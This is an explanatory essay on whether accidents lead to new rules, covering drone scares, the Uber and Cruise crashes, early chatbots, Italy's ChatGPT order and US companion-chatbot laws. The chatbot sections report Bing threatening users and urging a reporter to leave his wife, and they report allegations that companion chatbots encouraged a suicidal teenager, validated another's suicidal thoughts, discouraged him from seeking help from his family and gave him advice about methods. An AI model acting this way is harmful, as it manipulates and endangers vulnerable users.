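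Grayling told MPs that no restriction zone would have prevented a deliberate incident like Gatwick. The government widened the zone because airlines and airports had complained that the old one did not protect aircraft taking off or landing. It added strips that stretched 5 km from the ends of each runway. Air traffic controllers had asked for something similar, and their guild, GATCO, cited 81 reports of drones coming too close to aircraft between January and November 2018. Grayling counted 97 cases of irresponsible flying near airports that year. Those figures justify the zone fairly well even without Gatwick. From 13 March, anyone who wanted to fly inside the zone needed permission from the airport or its air traffic controllers (*New extended drone no-fly zone in place from today*, 2019).

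### Whether registration could have stopped the culprit

Deliberately closing an airport already carries a possible life sentence, so a fine for not registering is unlikely to deter someone willing to do it. Grayling said "We can pass new laws until the cows come home" and people would still break them. A register could not have identified the operator at Gatwick either, because nobody recovered a drone with a registration number to look up. If there was no drone, no rule about drones could have prevented the closure, although a better way of checking sightings might have shortened it.

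The best argument for registration in such cases is that if rules and tests reduce careless flying, officials should find it easier to recognise an attack. The local MP complained that the government had not called in the military until some 18 hours after the incident began, and Grayling explained that it had at first looked like ordinary careless flying, which airports had dealt with many times. But officials would still need some way to detect drones, and Grayling admitted that airports could not yet buy a ready-made system. A register on its own would have given the police a list of local owners to question, nearly all of them law-abiding.

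A drone that broadcasts its identity would be more useful. Several people proposed this to the FAA in 2015, and the agency answered that such equipment was beyond the scope of its rule. Grayling told MPs in 2019 to expect a European requirement within two or three years. An airport with a receiver could then tell a lost hobbyist from an operator who was hiding. An operator who was hiding could switch the signal off, but if a reported drone sent no signal, staff would at least know that they had an unusual problem or a false alarm.

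### The British rules in 2026

Britain now requires more of hobbyists than it did after Gatwick. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who flies a drone weighing 100 grams or more has had to pass a free online theory test, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules*. The threshold was previously 250 grams. The regulator says it wants to improve people's knowledge of the safety rules. The test has 40 multiple-choice questions, which FPV UK calls very simple in *UK CAA Drone Rule Changes Explained*, and candidates can keep the official drone code open in another tab, according to TechRadar's *UK drone laws just changed*. The test is unlikely to stop bad pilots from flying, but it does make people look at the rules.

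Britain also sets separate requirements for the pilot and the person responsible for the drone. The pilot needs a Flyer ID, which comes with passing the test and lasts five years. The person responsible needs an Operator ID, which costs £11.79 a year, for any drone or model aircraft of 250 grams or more, or of 100 grams or more if it has a camera. The table in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally* makes no distinction between a quadcopter and a traditional model of the same weight. Under these rules, the man in Washington would have had to take the test before flying his friend's drone outside. The test might have taught him not to fly in the middle of a capital city, but it would not have helped him regain control of the drone.

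T3 reports that the broadcasting requirement, known as Remote ID, already applies to new drones in three of the official classes. FPV UK, which represents model flyers, says it will extend from 1 January 2028 to older drones and home-built aircraft that weigh 100 grams or more and carry a camera. A hobbyist who puts a small camera in a home-made aeroplane of that weight will then have to fit a transmitter, but someone who builds a drone to close an airport can leave it out.

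## Two driverless-car crashes and the rules for other automated vehicles

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. The heaviest consequences of each crash fell on the company whose car was involved, whereas after the drone scares hobbyists who had done nothing wrong had to register. Most of the wider rules for automated vehicles are hard to trace to either crash.

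### Why the Uber car did not brake

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, was going about 44 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

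| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
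| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm and gradual slowing |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, yet each reclassification erased the record of her movement. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

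Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If only very hard or sudden braking could prevent a crash, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over, but it did not alert the driver. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A simple calculation suggests that braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it detected the danger would have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 mph.

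The Volvo also came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving the car, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. With the braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The safety driver was supposed to make up for all this, but her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which methamphetamine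 may have influenced.

Uber had made distraction more likely. The previous autumn it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had no safety division and rarely checked the video from inside its cars, even though those checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

### What the Tempe crash changed for other companies

Uber stopped testing on all public roads the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph and two people in each car.

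Toyota and Nvidia also paused their road tests, although no regulator had ordered them to. Toyota said it paused because the crash might have upset its test drivers, a concern unrelated to whether its own cars could fail in the same way.

Arizona did not change its rules for anyone else. In late 2019 another company could still test there as Uber had, with one person in the car and no application to the state. In Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, a state task force published guidance on testing automated vehicles in July 2018. The transport department had set up the task force in 2016, and members told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced the guidance. To test above 25 mph, a company had to put a second operator in the car or give a single operator enhanced training. It also had to plan for fatigue and inattention. Applying for a permit was voluntary,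 but all six companies that tested in the state did so.

This is the clearest case of the Tempe crash leading to a rule for other companies. The rule suits the accident well because it would have covered a car like Uber's, and a second person in the front seat would probably have objected to the operator watching a television show.

A rule change that followed the crash wasn't necessarily caused by it. California began to allow tests with nobody in the car in April 2018, two weeks after the crash, but it had approved those rules in February, and they loosened the law. The U.S. House had passed a bill in September 2017 to let companies put many more driverless cars on the road. The Senate's version died at the end of 2018. The crash probably hurt its chances, but some senators had objected on safety grounds before Herzberg died.

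The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, require every company testing automated vehicles to submit a safety assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered the whole industry to report crashes, but the order did not require safety assessments.

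### Whether rivals shared the cause of the Tempe crash

Discarding an object's history was a fault in Uber's code. The NTSB did not examine any rival's software, and other companies had written their own for different sensors, so the crash was weak evidence about how their cars tracked pedestrians. The fault was also fixable, since in Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

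Staffing also varied. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including Cruise, put two safety drivers in each car.

Inattention is much more likely to be a shared cause. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber's driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Any company that relied on a person to catch its software's mistakes ran the same risk, though a second operator or a camera that tracked the driver's gaze could reduce it.

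Ordinary cars with driver assistance carry this risk too. In a Level 2 system, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel can't have an inattentive driver. A rule based on the main cause of Herzberg's death would therefore cover many cars that people already own and leave out the most advanced driverless ones, even though people remember the crash as a failure of self-driving technology.

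NHTSA's 2021 reporting order covers both driverless and Level 2 systems. The order followed several crashes of Teslas with driver assistance switched on, and these seem a likelier reason for including Level 2 than the Tempe crash, which happened three years before the order.

### What Cruise's car did, and what Cruise reported

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but could not avoid her, and it stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

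According to the engineers Cruise hired to find the cause, the car had tracked the woman and the other vehicle correctly before the collision. But it wrongly classified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not register that it was already in the outermost lane.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with officials that day, staff played or tried to play a video that showed it, but did not mention it aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports, on 3 and 11 October, and first described it in a report on 3 November. Cruise had, however, given NHTSA the full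 video on 3 October.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, found that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The charge and the law firm's finding are not strictly contradictory, because the charge concerned a written report and the finding mostly concerned meetings with regulators, but Cruise's admission in a criminal case is better evidence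 than an inquiry it paid for.

### Penalties for Cruise and duties for everyone

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise then stopped operating nationwide. It recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reports. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

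None of these measures applied to Cruise's competitors. Limiting the recall to Cruise was sensible, since nobody had shown that another company's car would make the same mistake. But every driverless car needs some way to decide what to do after a collision, and stopping immediately is not always right, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway. Even if the error was unique to Cruise, regulators could reasonably have asked every operator how its car would detect a person underneath it.

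It is less clear whether the failure to report properly was particular to Cruise. Regulators depend on companies' own accounts of their crashes, and any company might be tempted to leave out an embarrassing detail. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it had to add details to four more of them, which suggests a habit at Cruise but is not evidence about other companies. The federal reporting order already required a description of what happened after a crash, so, as in the Gelsinger case, the accident was a stronger reason to enforce an existing rule than to write another.

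NHTSA loosened the federal order in June 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and it stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes involving driver assistance. If the Cruise crash affected federal regulators, it did not lead them to tighten this rule permanently.

### California's rules of 2026

California, by contrast, adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026 that impose stricter requirements on permits, reporting and enforcement for every maker of autonomous vehicles, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Companies must also produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. A regulator could use the safety case to ask how a company has addressed the risk of a person being under the car.

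Some of the new rules address complaints that predate the Cruise crash. In the summer of 2023, San Francisco's fire chief was already complaining that robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* reports that companies must now respond to calls from these crews within 30 seconds, and that local officials can use electronic boundaries to keep cars out of an emergency area. A 2024 state law had already called for these measures.

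Police can also now cite a driverless car for a moving violation. The same 2024 law had already provided for this, through notices to the companies, before a widely reported traffic stop that the headlines might suggest led to the new power. In that stop, in September 2025, officers in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn and found that they had no way to ticket it.

The stricter reporting and enforcement rules fit the Cruise case best. The case may well have influenced them, but they came two and a half years later, and the fit alone does not prove a connection.

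Of the vehicles the regulations cover, heavy trucks have the least connection to the two crashes. California had previously barred autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The new regulations allow larger vehicles for freight and public transport, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Truck companies need safety cases and up to 500,000 miles of testing, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A driverless truck could have the same problem as the Cruise car, and a person under a long trailer might be even harder to detect, so requiring safety cases from truck companies is reasonable even though neither crash involved a truck.

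The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the DMV in August, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). Days later the state issued its first truck-testing permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). The union wants the rules repealed, and its members have an obvious interest in protecting their jobs regardless of robotaxi crashes.

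Waymo's troubles have also mostly led to action against Waymo alone. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after one of its robotaxis drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The Austin school district counted at least 19 similar violations, and Waymo recalled its software in December. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. A rival's software could also mishandle a stopped school bus, but regulators could easily check that on a closed track.

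### A study of 17 events

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether 17 events changed how often incidents involving automated vehicles occurred. The events were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches. Using 75 incidents from a public database that relies mainly on news reports, they compared the six months before each event with the six months after. After correcting for testing so many events, they found no statistically significant change for any of them.

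The study could hardly have found one. The database averages about 0.62 incidents a month, with a variance of 0.75. Suppose that six typical months came before a new rule and that the rule then prevented every incident for the next six. The test statistic would be about

0.62 / √(0.75 / 6) = 1.75,

and it would need to reach about 2.23 to count as significant, even before the correction. A rule that worked perfectly would usually have failed this test.

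Abraham and colleagues expected nine of the events to raise the number of incidents and eight to lower it, but only three in each group did. They suggest that companies react so quickly to a crash that the six months afterwards include both the shock and the response. That is plausible for Uber, but there are too few incidents to distinguish this from chance. Herzberg's death and Uber's suspension also fall in the same month, so the study gives them the same figure and cannot separate their effects.

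News reports are a poor measure of safety. After Cruise stopped operating, incidents in the database rose slightly because of the press coverage, while the collisions Cruise had to report to California fell almost to zero. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly numbers in the database and in California's compulsory collision reports were only weakly correlated (0.12).

California also requires companies to report their mileage, which allows a fairer comparison. Between December 2020 and November 2024, they drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate seemed to fall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and some of the incidents happened outside California. A better study would use the compulsory collision reports to compare rates per mile before and after a rule, preferably alongside the rates of companies in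 another state that the rule did not cover.

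## Early chatbot failures: Tay, Bing and ChatGPT in Italy

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it replied to anyone who wrote to it. Within a day it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it down. Tay became one of the best-known AI failures, but no law seems to have followed.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that no regulation applied to Tay and that Microsoft's only response was a blog post. In it Peter Lee, a vice president, apologised, promised to learn from the episode, and defended the choice of Twitter as "the logical place for us to engage with a massive group of users". Richards and colleagues object that it is sensible to test a product on more and more people, but the next step need not be a massive group. Microsoft was more careful with its next English-language chatbot, Zo,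 which avoided subjects such as politics.

California passed a law in 2018 that requires bots to identify themselves if they pose as people to sell something or influence a vote. It is the nearest candidate for a law prompted by Tay, but it would not have covered Tay, which never pretended to be human.

### Bing's threats and declarations of love

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and let a limited number of people try it. It threatened some of them. It also told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

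Microsoft responded quickly. It said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day to address this. It began to relax the limits within days. Other companies' chatbots ran on similar models and might well have had the same weakness, so the case for a wide rule was stronger here than after some accidents that did lead to one.

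No such rule seems to have followed. Legislators may have mentioned Bing in debates. The EU's AI Act is the most obvious place to look for Bing's influence, but member states had already agreed in December 2022 that the Act should cover general-purpose AI. Lawmakers later wrote rules for chatbots that encourage emotional attachment, but only after the deaths of teenagers.

Tay and Bing did little lasting harm and Microsoft dealt with both quickly, but that is at most part of the explanation, because a few weeks after the Bing episode a fairly small data leak led the Italian authorities to restrict ChatGPT.

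### The leak and the nine demands

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own. The fault was in an open-source library that OpenAI used to fetch stored user data. According to OpenAI, requests and replies travelled along shared connections, and the software matched them by order. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its reply could stay in the connection and go to the next user. This usually produced an error message, but if the reply was the same type of data the next user had requested, the software treated it as valid and displayed it. A change OpenAI made to its servers that day caused many more cancellations.

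The leak could also expose subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and contacted everyone who might have been affected, including 440 people in Italy.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of the leak from the press. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order raised four other concerns: OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, it had no legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT gave false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it was doing about these problems. It blocked access from Italy, while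 saying that it believed it complied with the law, as Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) recount in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine demands.

| Demand | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to everyone, including non-users, how it trains on their data | Published a policy |
| Let people object to training on data about them from other sources | Offered a form to people in Europe |
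| Let people correct false statements about them, or have the data deleted if correction is impossible | Took requests, but was still researching correction |
| Show the privacy policy before people sign up | Added links |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let users keep their conversations out of training | Offered a form |
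| Ask users' ages when the service returned | Asked for a date of birth or a declaration of age |
| Plan real age checks and introduce them by 30 September | Hired an outside firm, Yoti |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance | Placed newspaper notices without agreeing them first |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had dealt with the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy about a month after the order.

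None of the nine demands concerned how OpenAI stored data or moved it between servers, so OpenAI could have met them all and had the same leak again. The demands addressed problems that the Garante considered serious apart from the leak. It had already acted on at least one of them in February, before the leak, when it blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, partly because nothing kept children out.

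Most of the demands also addressed things ChatGPT had in common with its rivals. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of its first-stage training data came from public sources, such as a large archive of web pages, and that it could not exclude all personal information. Any company that trained a chatbot on text from the web had the same problem, whereas the leak depended on one library and the way OpenAI used it. The Garante had gone from one fault to several unrelated faults in ChatGPT, but its order applied only to OpenAI.

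The demands changed ChatGPT, though some of the changes were weak. A child could type in a false date of birth. One of Yoti's later checks estimated age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, so some 11-year-olds would probably have passed as 13. On accuracy, OpenAI said it corrected errors where it could and otherwise kept the personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. That may satisfy someone whom ChatGPT has falsely called a criminal, but it falls short of making the model accurate.

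### Why the Garante could act in ten days

The Garante could act under existing law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU, whatever technology they use. The regulation also lets an authority temporarily restrict the use of personal data while it investigates, so the Garante did not have to prove a violation first. Under the Garante's own rules, its president could sign an urgent order without waiting for the other members.

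OpenAI also had no recognised base in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. When a company has such a base, the authority in that country normally leads on cases that affect several countries. Italians could still use Bing's chatbot, even though it ran on an OpenAI model and raised many of the same questions about training data. Two likely reasons are that the leak had drawn attention to ChatGPT rather than Bing, and that Microsoft had long had its European base in Ireland.

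A regulator can act quickly with a power it already has, but only within the limits of the law that created that power. The GDPR protects personal data, so the Garante could use it to address false statements about real people and, less directly, children's access. It would have been much less useful against Tay's insults or Bing's declaration of love. Britain's Ofcom met a similar limit with the standalone Grok chatbot.

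### The fine and the appeal

In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force on ChatGPT. The task force could not fine anyone, but its May 2024 report gave the authorities' preliminary shared views. They held, for example, that a company could not excuse a violation by saying that compliance was technically impossible, and that warning users about errors was not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

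On 2 November 2024 the Garante, Italy's privacy watchdog, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It had found that OpenAI trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, gave people too little information, lacked age checks and failed to run the earlier campaign properly. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported.

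The fine also covered OpenAI's failure to notify the Garante of the leak, though not the bug itself. OpenAI replied that it had told the Irish authority within the legal limit of 72 hours. It was about to open a subsidiary in Ireland, it said, and had assumed the Irish authority would pass the news on. That mistake is believable, but without the press reports the Garante might not have heard about the leak for some time.

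On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the Garante's whole decision because OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, without considering whether the company had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Ireland had recognised OpenAI's base there on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally opened its case and almost nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. The court ruled that it could do so only if it had already made a final decision when OpenAI acquired its Irish base. Since it had not, the court said it should have sent the case to Ireland, as other national authorities had done with theirs.

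The allegations remain open, and the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take them up (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The judgment casts little doubt on the emergency order of 2023. The court accepted that the Garante had opened its case lawfully and pointed out that the GDPR still lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. The emergency order took ten days and changed what ChatGPT users saw, whereas the fine took more than nineteen months and OpenAI has not had to pay it.

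### Accidents that led to no rules

People who study accidents and regulation usually start with a rule and look for the accident behind it, rather than starting with a case like Tay. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 accidents each lead to a new rule. A historian who starts with the 20 rules will find an accident behind every one, and may conclude that accidents produce rules. Someone who starts with the accidents will find that only 2% of them did. Only the second count helps predict what will happen after the next accident.

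In *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, Lupo (2023) describes the history of regulating technology as "a path studded with incidents". After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety to an agency that did not also promote production. The international aviation body introduced language tests for pilots and controllers after studying seven accidents that had killed 1,460 people. A European directive on dangerous substances is named after Seveso, the Italian town where a chemical leak occurred in 1976. All of Lupo's historical cases ended in rules, so they can show how an accident contributes to a rule but not how often it does.

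Lupo's evidence on AI fits the pattern less well. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when there was little evidence from incidents, and its list of high-risk uses does not closely match that evidence. Lupo found that police systems accounted for about 40% of the government incidents in one database and the justice system for under 6%, yet the proposal strictly regulated several uses of AI in courts. Lupo suggests that the controversy over COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, may have influenced the list, but says the study cannot measure how much incidents shaped it. The Commission may have been reasoning about what could go wrong, which is sensible before an accident happens.

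### How often a legal response follows

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by starting with a database of incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from three databases and used a language model to extract the responses reported in one news article about each. It found none in 2,803 of them. Of the 6,893 entries they went on to classify, between 33.5% and 44.6%, depending on the database, mentioned some legal, regulatory or enforcement action. As a share of all the entries, that is somewhere between

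0.335 × 6,893 / 9,705 = 0.24, or 24%, and

0.446 × 6,893 / 9,705 = 0.32, or 32%.

This is much higher than the Tay and Bing cases would lead one to expect, but it includes private lawsuits and arrests. Popchanovska and colleagues also count actions by regulators and governments separately from those by courts and police. Regulators or governments acted in about 17% of all entries in the two databases for which they give that number. That 17% still includes investigations and orders under existing law, like the Garante's, so the share of incidents reported in these databases that led to a new rule must be smaller, probably much smaller.

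The 17% could be too high, because journalists like to cover lawsuits and fines, and an incident may get into a database only because a regulator acted on it. It could also be too low, because an article written in the week of an accident can't mention a law passed two years later. The databases also leave out failures that no journalist noticed, which almost certainly didn't lead to laws, so including them would lower the share.

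Richards and colleagues get a lower figure from one of the same databases. Its editors had tagged at least one report as a response for only 48 of 962 incidents (5%), and few of those responses were laws. However, the editors began tagging only in 2023 and mainly looked for statements by the companies responsible, so they will have missed many legal responses.

Companies may well withdraw or restrict a product, as Microsoft did with Tay and Bing, more often than governments make a rule, but estimates of how often they do differ widely. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of 480 incidents. Their keyword search probably caught some articles that use the word "suspended" about something else, and they left out scams and other deliberate misuse. Popchanovska and colleagues found restrictions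 on a system or its use in only about a fifth to a quarter of the entries they classified.

The strongest demands for new laws in Richards's sample came after incidents in which nobody knew who had made or used the AI system. These were 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a tagged response, and most involved deepfakes. In one, fake nude pictures of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated among students in 2023. Police never recovered the images, but the state promised new legislation, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill to make sharing such pictures a crime. With only 48 incidents, the pattern could be partly chance. Still, it suggests that Tay led to no law partly because everyone knew the chatbot was Microsoft's and the company had already switched it off.

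## Teenagers' deaths and the laws on companion chatbots

American states began to write laws about chatbots after two teenagers died by suicide, whereas Tay, Bing and the Italian order seem to have led to no new ones. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after long use of a character on Character.AI, an app where people chat with fictional personas. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

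Character.AI's personas offer company, while ChatGPT is a general assistant that people also use for homework, recipes and code. A law about companion chatbots clearly fits Character.AI, but much of the argument has been about whether such a law should cover ChatGPT too.

### What the families allege and how the companies reply

In October 2024, Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology. *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a California Legislature bill analysis, summarises both families' cases. Sewell had formed a romantic and sexual attachment to a character he named after one in *Game of Thrones*. When he told it that he sometimes thought about suicide, it told him not to talk like that. In their last conversation he spoke only of coming home to it, and it encouraged him. Garcia alleged that the company had designed the character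 to imitate a human relationship and that it had groomed her son.

Adam's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him advice about methods.

Character.AI expressed sorrow, added safety features and argued that the right to free speech protected its chatbot's output. A newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight, *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire*, reported that a federal judge declined to accept that argument in May 2025 and let the case go ahead. In November the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. According to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026), Character.AI and Google agreed on 7 January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with the family of Juliana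 Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had also died by suicide. The terms are sealed, and Garcia's suit ended without a finding on whether the character contributed to Sewell's death.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The transcripts are much better evidence of what the chatbots wrote than of what they caused. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the number of people was roughly

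800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million a week.

Some of the teenagers who died after talking to ChatGPT would have died even if it had answered every message well, so a death that follows a conversation is weak evidence on its own that the chatbot caused it. But a chatbot that discourages a suicidal boy from talking to his family has failed badly, whether or not a better answer would have saved him.

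### How New York and California define a companion

New York passed the first of these laws in May 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit but before the Raines', and it took effect that November. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and every three hours if the conversation continues.

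California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes similar duties. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include crisis referrals. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured when an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

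The two laws differ more in their definitions than in the duties they impose. The table compares New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| Clause | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | "Designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship | "Capable of meeting a user's social needs" with human-like responses |
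| Memory | Must retain information from earlier sessions | Must be able to sustain a relationship across interactions |
| Unprompted questions about emotions | Required | Not required |
| Ongoing personal conversation | Required | Not required |
| Customer service | Exempt if a business uses the system solely for this | Exempt if the bot is "used only for" this |
| Research and productivity | Exempt if "primarily designed and marketed" for this | Exempt if "used only for" this |
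| Video games | No exemption | Exempt if the character can discuss only the game |
| Smart speakers | No exemption | Exempt if the device forms no lasting relationship and is unlikely to stir emotions |

New York joins its three conditions with "and", so a chatbot must meet all three to count as a companion. California's definition is looser because it describes a chatbot that can meet social needs "including by" having human features and sustaining a relationship, so these could be examples rather than requirements. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats both as part of the test but still finds California's definition slightly broader.

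Late amendments to California's bill exempted games and smart speakers and replaced outside audits with reports by the companies themselves. The bill lost some support as a result, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

### The two definitions applied to five products

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | Covered | Covered if it remembers the user and asks about feelings unprompted |
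| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Shop's service bot | Not covered | Not covered |
| Game character that talks only about the game | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered |
| Smart speaker that sets timers and plays music | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered |

Both legislatures had role-play personas in mind. But a developer could make a persona that forgets everything after each session and never asks how the user feels. New York's definition would not cover it, even though it might still harm a user in a single long night of conversation.

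The laws are hardest to apply to general assistants. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and a modern assistant can certainly hold a friendly conversation and return to it the next day. The productivity exemption would cover the assistant only if people used it for nothing else. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims expects a growing share of chatbots to meet the definition as AI improves. In New York, the company could argue that it designed and marketed the assistant primarily for research and efficiency, and that the assistant doesn't ask emotional questions unprompted. Mondaq's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reads the law as covering any chatbot that acts as a companion, which is possible but fits awkwardly with the word "designed".

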